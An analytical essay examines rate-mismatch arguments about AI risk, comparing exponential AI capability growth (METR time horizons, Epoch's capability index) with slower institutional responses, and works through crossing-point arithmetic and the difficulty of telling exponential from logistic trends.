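# Exponential AI, linear institutions: rate-mismatch arguments about AI risk and when they mislead

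## What the argument says and what it assumes

A rate-mismatch argument predicts harm when one quantity grows exponentially and the response that should keep it in check grows linearly or not at all, because the first will eventually overtake the second. Many warnings about artificial intelligence take this form. The fast-growing quantity is the abilities of AI systems, or the volume of text and code they produce. The slower response comes from legislatures, workers learning new trades, people who check machine output, and engineers who repair insecure software.

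*Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, is a current example. Amodei writes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at such companies, while Congress can take several years to act. In that time, he writes, AI could go "from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses", meaning a data centre full of systems with the abilities of brilliant people. He calls this a "mismatch in timescale" and worries that the policies now under way are at least a year behind.

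The oldest well-known model for rate-mismatch arguments is Thomas Malthus's *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). Malthus held that unchecked population grows geometrically, doubling every 25 years, as it had in the young United States. He assumed that food could grow only arithmetically, with Britain adding, at best, as much every 25 years as it produced when he wrote. If both start at 1, population reaches 512 and food 10 after 225 years, and 4,096 and 13 after 300. Malthus used this widening ratio, which he did not expect to occur, to show how strongly misery and vice must always be holding population down. The forecast failed, mainly because food production sped up and families shrank. Malthus had American figures for population growth, but his limit on food growth rested on little more than the judgement that nobody could reasonably hope for better.

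### Four kinds of growth

In mathematics, "exponential" describes the shape of a curve, though in everyday speech it means "very fast". Three other shapes are easy to confuse or contrast with it. In each formula below, $x(t)$ is the size of the quantity at time $t$, and $x_0$ is its starting size.

- *Linear growth* adds the same amount in every period: $x(t) = x_0 + at$. An agency that hires 20 more inspectors each year grows linearly.
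- *Exponential growth* multiplies by the same factor in every period: $x(t) = x_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$, where $d$ is the doubling time. An unpaid debt at 7% interest doubles about every ten years.
- *Logistic growth* starts almost exponentially and flattens towards a ceiling $K$: $x(t) = K/(1+e^{-r(t-m)})$. Here $r$ sets the steepness, and $m$ is the inflection point, at which the curve has reached half the ceiling and stops steepening. Yeast in a jar of sugar water multiplies this way until the sugar runs short.
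- *Hyperbolic growth* has a doubling time that itself shrinks, so that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date $T$: $x(t) = C/(T-t)$, where $C$ is a constant. If $T$ is ten years off, the first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, and the one after that fifteen months.

Exponential growth can be slow. In *The Exponential Age*, Azhar counts a technology as exponential if its performance for a given price improves by more than 10% every year. At exactly 10%, performance doubles in a little over seven years. The computing power used to train the leading AI models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026). Both rates are exponential, but a regulator would face far more change over a decade at the second.

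### Five premises and a conclusion

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises.

1. *Growth*: the fast side grows exponentially.
2. *Slowness*: the response grows linearly, or does not grow.
3. *Relevance*: the gap between the two measured quantities is what causes the harm.
4. *Independence*: the response does not speed up as the gap opens.
5. *Persistence*: both trends last until the crossing point, the date at which the fast quantity overtakes the slow one.

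Therefore harm follows, at about the crossing point.

Together, the assumptions of growth, slowness and persistence guarantee a crossing, because an exponential curve eventually passes any straight line, however far ahead the line starts. The argument needs separate support for its claims that the crossing will hurt people and that those on the slow side won't change course as they see it coming, since neither follows from the mathematics. The certainty of the crossing probably explains much of the argument's appeal, because readers who accept the shapes of the two curves feel that the rest must follow.

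Writers most often leave unstated the premise that the growing quantity matters. A firm's unread email can grow exponentially for years without doing damage if nearly all of it is junk. The argument also assumes that both sides can be measured in the same unit, since otherwise one can't overtake the other, and "AI capability" and "the speed of law" don't obviously share one.

A response that has been slow so far may still speed up once the threat is plain, so slowness alone does not show that its pace is independent of the threat. Amodei argues for independence directly in the case of jobs. Employment recovered after earlier technological upheavals, partly because cheaper production raised demand and partly because people moved to the work in which machines had the smallest advantage over them, but Amodei suspects that AI moves too fast for these mechanisms. This is a claim about the maximum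 speed of adaptation, and it needs its own evidence. For legislation, the same essay ends with evidence against independence. Amodei says that visible risks and a public backlash have made policymakers unusually open to acting. If so, the threat is already prompting a response, but it is unclear how long that response will take.

One can also accept the argument's claims about the present but reject its assumption that the mismatch will persist. HKS Student Policy Review's *Wrangling with Explosive AI Growth* describes AI as accelerating faster than institutions can plausibly adapt, but predicts that growth will slow as electric power, chips and data run short. The essay recommends investment in infrastructure and warns against onerous regulation.

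### Who has used the argument, and for what

The longest-running modern version of the argument comes from lawyers, who call it the pacing problem because technology changes faster than the law that governs it. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects the work of an Arizona State University project on the problem. In privacy law, for example, legislators write a rule around the information technology of the day, the technology changes, and the new practice falls outside the rule's wording. The result is either an obsolete rule or no rule. In the book's foreword, the philosopher Peter French warns that the lag, if society lets it increase, "will grow exponentially" until law and ethics become an antique. If technology grows exponentially and law grows linearly, the gap between them will eventually grow exponentially.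 That conclusion depends on both assumptions, and French's image of sprinting technologies and plodding legal systems compares their speeds without measuring how either grows.

The premise that technology outpaces institutions does not determine which policy to adopt. Adam Thierer, an analyst who favours light regulation, discussed this "pacing problem" in The Bridge (2018), quoting the writer Larry Downes's version of it: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Thierer concluded that governments should replace rigid top-down rules with "soft law", such as industry standards and codes of practice, and that for innovators the pacing problem is often closer to a "pacing benefit". One of his examples is the US Department of Justice's attempt to break up Microsoft in the late 1990s. While the case dragged on, the browsers Firefox and Chrome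 became serious competitors to Microsoft's own, and according to Thierer the market made the case moot. One antitrust case, picked by an advocate, can't show that this is usual, but it does show that a harm can shrink while the law lags behind.

Amodei draws both conclusions in a single essay. Because of the mismatch, he calls for more regulation of AI itself, with compulsory third-party testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block dangerous ones. For the same reason, he calls for faster approval of medicines that AI helps to discover, since a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulators and a surge of new candidates would overload the system.

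Other writers put the human mind on the slow side. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, contrasted an "intuitive linear" view of progress with a "historical exponential" one. A short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, people remember the recent past best, and so they extend the straight line. Kurzweil's example is the internet. Over two years in the 1980s it went from 20,000 to 80,000 connected computers and the general public noticed nothing; a decade later it went from 20 million to 80 million, again in two years, and everyone noticed. The growth rate was the same both times. Kurzweil also reckoned that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that a century of progress at the 2001 rate would take only 25 years. (That works if each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end. Continuous compounding gives about 30.)

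Kurzweil claimed that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, which is more than the growth premise requires. In his data, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years before 1950 and every year by 2001. Even such a curve never reaches infinity on a particular date, as a hyperbola does, and Kurzweil accepted that growth rates stay finite. His essay also did not predict harm. He thought that people as they are could not keep up, but he expected them to merge with their machines and become far cleverer, which amounts to denying independence.

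O'Neill and colleagues make the same point about linear intuition and AI, quoting the physicist Albert Bartlett's remark that the "greatest shortcoming of the human race" is its failure to understand the exponential function. They fear that policymakers will underestimate the speed of change, and they use the argument to support an economy that no longer aims at growth.

Azhar, a writer and technology investor, widened the slow side of the comparison to institutions in general. Azhar argues that laws, regulations, taxes and informal customs "tend to evolve at a linear rate", and blames the "exponential gap" between them and technology for tensions over market power, workers' pay and democracy. Gabe and Shimi went further in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* in November 2026, arguing that institutions are weakening while technological shocks arrive faster. They think this matters because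 destructive uses of a new technology are easier to find than constructive ones, so a society that can't absorb the shock in time suffers the worst part of it. They reach the most extreme conclusion of the group, expecting human extinction by default if AI development goes on as it has.

Most of these writers give figures for technology but only describe institutions in words, much as Malthus did with people and food. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives figures for both sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that worldwide human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster. This difference hardly matters while AI's share of the total is small. Once AI's share rivals the human share, the growth rate of the total jumps towards AI's own rate, and a century's worth of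 technological progress could fit into less than a decade. New weapons, new means of seizing power and other developments would then force institutions used to having decades to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider letting advanced AI handle these decisions as well, but argue that this will not always be possible in time.

The figure of 500 compares yearly percentage increases. On their estimate, AI labour multiplies about 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400%, against roughly 4% for human researchers. At those rates, AI labour doubles in two and a half months and human researchers in nearly 18 years, a ratio of about 80. That is still an enormous difference, but 80 is a better measure than 500 of how much faster AI labour is growing.

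The estimate also treats AI and human researchers unevenly. It includes every gain in computing power and algorithmic efficiency for AI but measures human research only by the number of researchers, although their computers improve every year too. The components of the 25-fold figure also depend on each other. If algorithms stopped improving, investors would probably buy fewer chips. Neither objection comes close to closing the gap between the two rates today, but the second matters to whether the gap will last, because several trends could fail at once.

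### A worked crossing

Some arithmetic shows which of these disagreements matter most. Let the fast side start at 1 and double every six months, so that it quadruples each year. Let the response start at 100 and add 20 a year. They cross when

$$4^t = 100 + 20t,$$

which trial and error puts at about 3.7 years. For most of that time the response looks safe. After two years it leads by 140 to 16, and after three by 160 to 64. A year after that it has lost, by 180 to 256.

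| Version of the example | Crossing point |
|---|---|
| As above | 3.7 years |
| Response adds 40 a year, not 20 | 4.0 years |
| Whole response doubled: starts at 200, adds 40 a year | 4.3 years |
| Whole response ten times as large: starts at 1,000, adds 200 a year | 5.5 years |
| Response starts at 100 and doubles every 12 months | 6.6 years |
| Original response, but fast side doubles every 12 months | 8.0 years |
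| Response starts at 100 and also doubles every 6 months | never |

Doubling the whole response, which for a government might mean twice the staff and twice the recruitment forever, delays the crossing by only about half a year. The fast side needs just one more doubling to pass a target twice as high, and that takes six months. The response's own growth in the meantime adds a few weeks. A tenfold response delays the crossing by less than two years.

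Changes to growth rates do far more. If the fast side takes 12 months to double, the crossing moves out to about eight years. If the response doubles as quickly as the threat, it keeps its hundredfold lead indefinitely. When both sides grow exponentially there is an exact formula. With a starting ratio $R$ of response to threat, and doubling times $d_f$ for the fast side and $d_s$ for the slow,

$$t = \frac{\log_2 R}{1/d_f - 1/d_s}.$$

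The crossing time depends on the starting levels only through a logarithm, which reduces the effect of large differences between them. It depends directly on the growth rates and increases without limit as they approach each other.

The formula also shows that the argument requires the institutional response to be much slower, but not necessarily linear. Downes wrote "incrementally", and an institution that improves by 5% a year is, strictly speaking, improving exponentially. If such a response starts at 100, the fast side still passes it after 3.4 years.

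MacAskill and Moorhouse's comparison behaves in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that AI's cognitive labour is now a thousandth of humanity's. If it grows 25-fold a year, it matches humanity's in 2.2 years. If it is now only a millionth, catching up takes only another 2.2 years, so even a thousandfold disagreement about AI's current level makes a modest difference to the timing. But if AI labour grows fivefold a year, closing the thousandfold gap takes 4.4 years, twice as long.

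This is a reason to doubt confident forecasts as much as complacent ones. At Azhar's threshold of 10% growth a year, the fast side in the worked example would take almost 78 years to catch up with the response. With a six-month doubling time, it catches up only if it doubles more than seven times without slowing. Uncertainty about whether the doubling time is six months or twelve leaves the catch-up date uncertain by more than four years, while misjudging the size of the whole response by a factor of two shifts the date by about six months.

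## Whether AI capability grows exponentially depends on the unit

The growth premise requires some measure of AI that rises exponentially. The best-known candidate is the time horizon, produced by METR, a non-profit research organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes about half the time. For the best models, this length has been doubling every few months. Epoch AI, another research organisation, scores many of the same models on a different scale, on which the best scores rise linearly.

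### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gave each a length, meaning the time it takes a person. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes three seconds, writing a program that converts data from one format to another with only examples to show the rules takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of its successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary mean would. The researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks that had no human timings.

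AI models then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and for each model Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to the decline:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a human, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is exactly one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. It has no bearing on whether progress over the years will follow a logistic curve.

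The same formula gives the horizon for any other success rate. At 80% it is $h/4^{1/\beta}$, which in the 2025 data was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, so its 80% horizon was only about 20 or 25 minutes.

People commonly misread the horizon in two ways. It measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI takes, and an AI usually completes a two-hour task in much less than two hours. The 50% is also an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On 90-minute to three-hour tasks, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

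The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. From GPT-2 to o3, the line gave a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, METR put the doubling time at 131 days for models released after 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update that November, put it at about 3.6 months. At these three rates, the horizon grows 3.4-fold, sevenfold and tenfold a year.

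The three figures cover different years and different tasks, so part of the change could come from differences in measurement. Still, progress seems to have sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) estimated that the doubling time was about 185 days during 2024 and 135 days during 2025, on the tasks METR was then using.

### The same progress as a straight line

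Epoch AI's measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines a model's results on many benchmarks, the standard tests used in AI research, into a single score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) explains why comparing models across several years requires combining many tests. A benchmark that is hard today may be nearly solved within months, after which it can't separate good models from better ones, while one hard enough to last gives every current model a score near zero.

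Ho and colleagues did this by giving each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$, and assuming that

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big).$$

The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%, and $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same test, just as chess ratings can compare players who have never met. The fit does not use release dates.

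Epoch AI plotted the record-setting scores against time, using data from September 2026, and they fell close to two straight lines. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, had gained 14 points a year since the first one appeared in September 2024. Earlier record-holders and other models not trained to do this had gained 6 points a year.

One equation connects this steady climb with METR's exponential. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's horizons and found that

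$$\text{time horizon} \approx e^{3.69\,C_m - 4.58}$$

fitted fairly well, explaining 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Each fixed addition to $C_m$ multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the horizon by 7.6 and so doubles it about every four months. The published index uses smaller units, with roughly 24 ECI points to one of the original ones. On that conversion, 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling time of a little under four months, close to METR's latest figure, and 6 points a year to about nine months.

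The table below compares the two measures for five models. The horizon for GPT-4 comes from Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The rounded horizons for the two Claude models, made by Anthropic, come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The last column is the number of doublings from one minute to the horizon.

| Model | Released | ECI | 50% time horizon | Doublings from one minute |
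|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 4 minutes | 2.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 110 minutes | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 137 minutes | 7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | about 5 hours | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | about 12 hours | 9.5 |

Over three years, the horizon grew 180-fold in minutes, which is a rise from 2 to 9.5 in doublings. A chart of the doublings column would look much more like the ECI. Even so, the horizon and the ECI aren't interchangeable. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have the same ECI score, but Opus 4.5's horizon is about twice as long. The equation describes a tendency across many models and can be far off for any one of them.

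Whether AI progress is accelerating also depends on the unit. A horizon that doubles every four months gains more hours each year than the year before, so a chart in hours curves steeply upwards. On a logarithmic chart, the same history is a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) took the logarithm of METR's horizons before looking for an acceleration, so steady exponential growth would not count as one. Even by this stricter standard, progress on three of the four measures Epoch AI examined had sped up two- to threefold with the arrival of reasoning models. Progress had not sped up on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

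### Which scale is right

Describing progress as linear or exponential requires an interval scale, on which each unit means the same amount everywhere. Celsius is an interval scale because the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. A ranking is not, because the winner of a race may finish one second ahead of the next runner, who may finish a minute ahead of the third. A ranking of AI models can therefore show that this year's models are better than last year's, but not whether the improvement was larger than the previous year's.

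Claims that capability has doubled also require a scale with a true zero, which the ECI lacks. On the 2025 paper's scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, an increase of 66%. On the published index, they score 126 and 150, an increase of 19%. Neither percentage is meaningful, because Epoch AI could have put the zero elsewhere.

The ECI's equal steps are also partly an assumption. On a benchmark with $\alpha_b = 1$, the S-shaped curve counts a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 73% to 88% as one unit of capability each. Ho and colleagues chose this curve because it is simple and roughly matches how scores tend to rise. A different S-shape would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others, though it probably wouldn't turn the whole line into an exponential. It is harder to know how much a point on the index matters outside the tests. The index measures how readily a model scores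 well on benchmarks. If the last few points before some threshold let a model run a laboratory or a company, an enormous change in what models can do could appear as a straight line on the index.

METR measures AI capability in hours of human work, a real unit with a true zero, but one that needn't measure ability. People take far longer over harder problems. Someone who fills in an easy crossword in ten minutes may need three hours for a difficult one, and few would call the second puzzle 18 times as difficult. If human time rises exponentially with difficulty, then an AI that gets steadily better at harder tasks will show an exponential time horizon because of how long those tasks take people.

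Some of METR's own evidence supports this. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix problems in METR's software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The length of a task therefore depends heavily on who does it. Much of the difference came from the maintainers' familiarity with the code, so the ratio of completion times doesn't measure relative intelligence.

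Treating hours as a measure of ability also gives an odd result. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Taken at face value, the horizon rose from five hours to twelve, so one new version added more than all earlier AI progress combined. Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the odd result does not depend on that estimate, because each time a quantity doubles, it grows by as much as it had in all the time before.

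METR's formula assumes that every doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and instead estimated how difficulty changes with task length from the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for an AI, but that METR's assumption holds up well outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

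Their version predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting better than the METR-style version did, on all 12 accuracy measures they used. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their result matters more for interpreting individual jumps and future growth, because the straight-line relationship between time and difficulty may not hold for longer tasks. If tasks of 50 to 500 hours were about equally hard for an AI, a small improvement could look like a tenfold leap. If difficulty instead rose steeply in that range, real progress would look like a stall.

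Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly from which tasks it solved, then rescaled the results to fit METR's scale. These estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how able the models are at its tasks, and a slightly worse record of how long those tasks take humans.

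The best reply to these objections is that working time matters whether or not it measures intelligence. Employers pay for labour by the hour, and a manager deciding what to hand over to an AI wants to know whether it can finish a day's task. Seismologists similarly measure earthquakes by both magnitude and energy, with each step in magnitude representing about 32 times as much energy, and they don't argue over which is the true size. For AI, hours of human work are at least as meaningful in practice as an index built from test scores, and growth measured in hours has been exponential.

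I think this reply succeeds, but it proves less than a rate-mismatch argument needs.

AI's effect on jobs depends on how much work it can take over, which does not grow in proportion to its time horizon. Suppose a firm's tasks range from one minute to a working month of 167 hours, with the same total amount of work in each doubling of task length. That range spans about 13 doublings, so each doubling of the horizon puts another 7.5% of the firm's work within AI's reach. At METR's latest rate, the share within reach would grow linearly, by about 25 percentage points a year, but would still reach 100% in four years.

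If both sides use the same unit, they cross at the same time whether that unit is hours or the logarithm of hours. In the first section's worked example, taking logarithms straightens the fast curve and bends the response, but the two still meet after 3.7 years because logarithms never change which of two numbers is larger. Without a shared unit, even whether the curves differ in shape depends on the measures chosen. Plotting METR's hours alongside the number of laws a parliament passes would give an exponential and a line, while plotting ECI points alongside the same laws could give two lines.

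### Firm doubling times, uncertain levels

METR's time horizons are much less certain than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, concentrating on the human timings. METR treats each task's length as known exactly, although some lengths are based on a few attempts and others on an expert's guess. It also leaves out the attempts in which people failed. When the reanalysis carried these uncertainties through the whole calculation, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

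The horizons moved much more. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the timings, as large as the typical difference between people, would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. It would not change the doubling time, because it multiplies every horizon by the same factor. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would shift the date when models reach a given horizon by only a little over four months.

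If the error in measured task length grows with the length of the task, it would change the slope of METR's trend line. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the true horizon would be growing faster than METR's chart shows.

The level also depends on which tasks one chooses. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, and cautioned that the resulting horizons depend on the human baseline and the type of task. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but with very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

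### From tests to real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with complete instructions and answers that a program can check. This probably favours AI, because developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training reinforces those that score well. Reinforcement learning works best where scoring is automatic, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found is concentrated in those two fields and may not extend to work that is harder to check.

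Kwa and colleagues looked for such a difference by rating their longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features such as whether the situation changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is some evidence that messiness lowers performance without slowing its growth, although a program could mark the answers to even the messiest of these tasks.

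The November 2026 update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers found none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The zero result on test design shows that the models are not yet good enough, but not how far off they are or how fast they are improving. So for work like designing tests, no measurement yet supports or contradicts the growth premise.

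OpenAI reported in November 2026 that when its staff delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, AI completed 46% of them without help, up from 23% in March. The technology writer Ramez Naam has compared real-world results with extrapolations from METR's horizons, and METR's formula allows a rough version of that comparison. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, as in the 2025 paper, a model with a 12-hour horizon, like Opus 4.6, should complete about 77% of three-hour tasks. Even if its true horizon were only 5.3 hours, the bottom of the confidence interval, it should complete 62%. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March, scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on the ECI, yet the success rate OpenAI's staff saw that month was 23%.

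One explanation is that real work is messier than METR's tests. Another is that the two sets of figures are based on different measures of task length. METR's times come from people new to the task, while OpenAI's staff know their own software. If the staff judged task length by their own pace, METR's finding about contractors and maintainers suggests that their three-hour task would take a newcomer 15 to 54 hours. The formula predicts a success rate of 21% to 45% for tasks that long, and the March figure falls within that range. The difference in measurement could therefore account for the whole gap, although the figures don't show that it does.

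The rate of improvement is easier to compare, because a constant difference between the clocks cancels out. Under the same assumption about the 80% horizon, a rise from 23% to 46% means the horizon for this work doubled about 1.8 times in eight months, or once every four and a half months. That is slower than METR's 3.6 months but faster than the 2025 paper's seven months. On this evidence, progress on METR's tests carries over to software companies' work, at a lower level and perhaps a somewhat slower pace.

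Two data points from one company can't support much more than that. The staff also chose what to delegate, so the figures understate the progress if staff handed over harder work as the models improved, and overstate it if staff learned which tasks suit an AI. OpenAI's employees are also unusually skilled users of its products, so other firms may well see lower success rates. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its measure, says that estimating how much an AI speeds people up requires detailed records of how they work, such as screen recordings, as well as the AI's time horizon.

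How fast OpenAI's percentages appear to change also depends on which share is measured. The share of tasks that AI completed unaided doubled from 23% to 46%, while the share that still needed a person fell from 77% to 54%, a drop of less than a third. A share of 46% can double only once more before reaching 100%, so it can't keep growing exponentially, even though the doubling sounds like exponential growth.

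## Telling an exponential from a logistic curve

A rate-mismatch argument holds only if its fast trend lasts until the crossing point. No exponential lasts forever, because every process eventually runs out of something, so sceptics often answer a steeply rising chart by drawing an S-curve through the same points. But the early part of a logistic curve is almost exactly exponential, so we can't tell the two apart from the data until the bend is close.

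### How a ceiling hides

A logistic curve with ceiling $K$ obeys

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r\,x\left(1 - \frac{x}{K}\right).$$

While $x$ is tiny compared with $K$, the bracket is almost 1 and $x$ grows exponentially at the rate $r$. The exponential that matches this early growth is $E(t) = Ke^{r(t-m)}$, where $m$ is again the inflection point. Dividing the logistic formula by $E$ gives

$$\frac{x}{E} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{r(t-m)}} = 1 - \frac{x}{K}.$$

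The logistic curve lies below its matching exponential by a percentage equal to the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. The gap is 1% at 1% of the ceiling, 10% at 10%, and 50% at the inflection point, which is halfway to the ceiling.

METR could not reliably detect a 10% shortfall in its time horizons. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), capping task lengths at eight hours alone lowers the 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. The sampling error is much larger. *How to game the METR plot* quotes a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so even a 50% shortfall would fall within the interval.

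Combining many models partly cancels random errors, but the trend is still uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's central estimate of the doubling time since 2023 as 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161. Growth 10% slower than the central estimate would mean a doubling time of 146 days, which is within that interval.

A shortfall of 50% is also small when measured in time. It puts a model one doubling behind the exponential, which is less than four months at METR's latest rate. At the inflection point, the newest model could therefore be mistaken for a slightly delayed release.

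With perfect measurements, three points would be enough to fix $K$, $r$ and $m$. But as *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out, this works only if the curve is logistic, and many S-curves aren't. Suppose the slowing term is $(x/K)^4$ instead of $x/K$. At 10% of the ceiling, growth has slowed by one part in 10,000, and at half the ceiling by only 6%. Such a curve looks exponential until it has almost reached the limit. The cause of the eventual slowdown may also be absent from the early data. The first buyers of a new product are enthusiasts, and if everyone else behaves differently, data about enthusiasts won't show where sales will stop.

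Sometimes we know the ceiling without having to estimate it from the data. An epidemic can't infect more people than there are, and an AI can't complete more than 100% of a firm's tasks. Time horizons have no obvious ceiling of this kind.

### When a ceiling matters

Raising a logistic curve's ceiling tenfold delays its bend by $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ doublings. That delay is about a year if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and just under two years at the seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper. Two forecasters who disagree tenfold about the limits of AI may therefore disagree by only a year or two about when progress will visibly slow.

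For an argument about risk, the ceiling has to be compared with the level at which the harm begins. Call that level $D$. If the ceiling is higher than $D$, the logistic curve still gets there, later than its matching exponential by

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{1 - D/K}$$

doublings.

| Ceiling | Delay in doublings | Delay if each doubling takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the dangerous level | 0.15 | 17 days |
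| Twice the dangerous level | 1 | 3.6 months |
| 10% above the dangerous level | 3.5 | about a year |
| At or below the dangerous level | never reaches it | never reaches it |

"All exponentials end" is a good reply to a warning only when there is some reason to think growth will stop below the dangerous level, or barely above it. A limit at twice that level delays the danger by less than four months.

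If the response keeps growing, a ceiling on the threat can also make the crossing temporary. In the first section's worked example, the threat overtakes the steadily growing response after 3.7 years, when both are at about 174. With a ceiling of 1,000, the crossing comes at 3.9 years. With a ceiling of 250, it comes after about five years, and the response passes the threat again roughly two and a half years later. With a ceiling of 200, the threat never catches up. A linearly growing response eventually exceeds any fixed ceiling, so institutions that fall behind may later recover, although some harm done in the meantime could be permanent.

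### The June 2025 inflection point

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that the trend in METR's data had already begun to flatten. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 record-setting models in the data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared in February 2026. Kwa and colleagues had fitted a logistic curve to earlier data and reported an inflection point far in the future.

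The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of about two hours. If that was half the ceiling, horizons would level off at around four.

Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation for the shape. They treated reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies what the underlying "base" model can do:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(t)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(t)\big).$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, $b$ is the quality of base models and $r$ is the quality of reasoning, which counts only for models trained to reason. The constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set how much each contributes. When both $b$ and $r$ are logistic, the fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base models, shortly after the first reasoning model appeared, and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

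To compare the curves, they calculated each one's mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the predicted and the measured horizons.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 |

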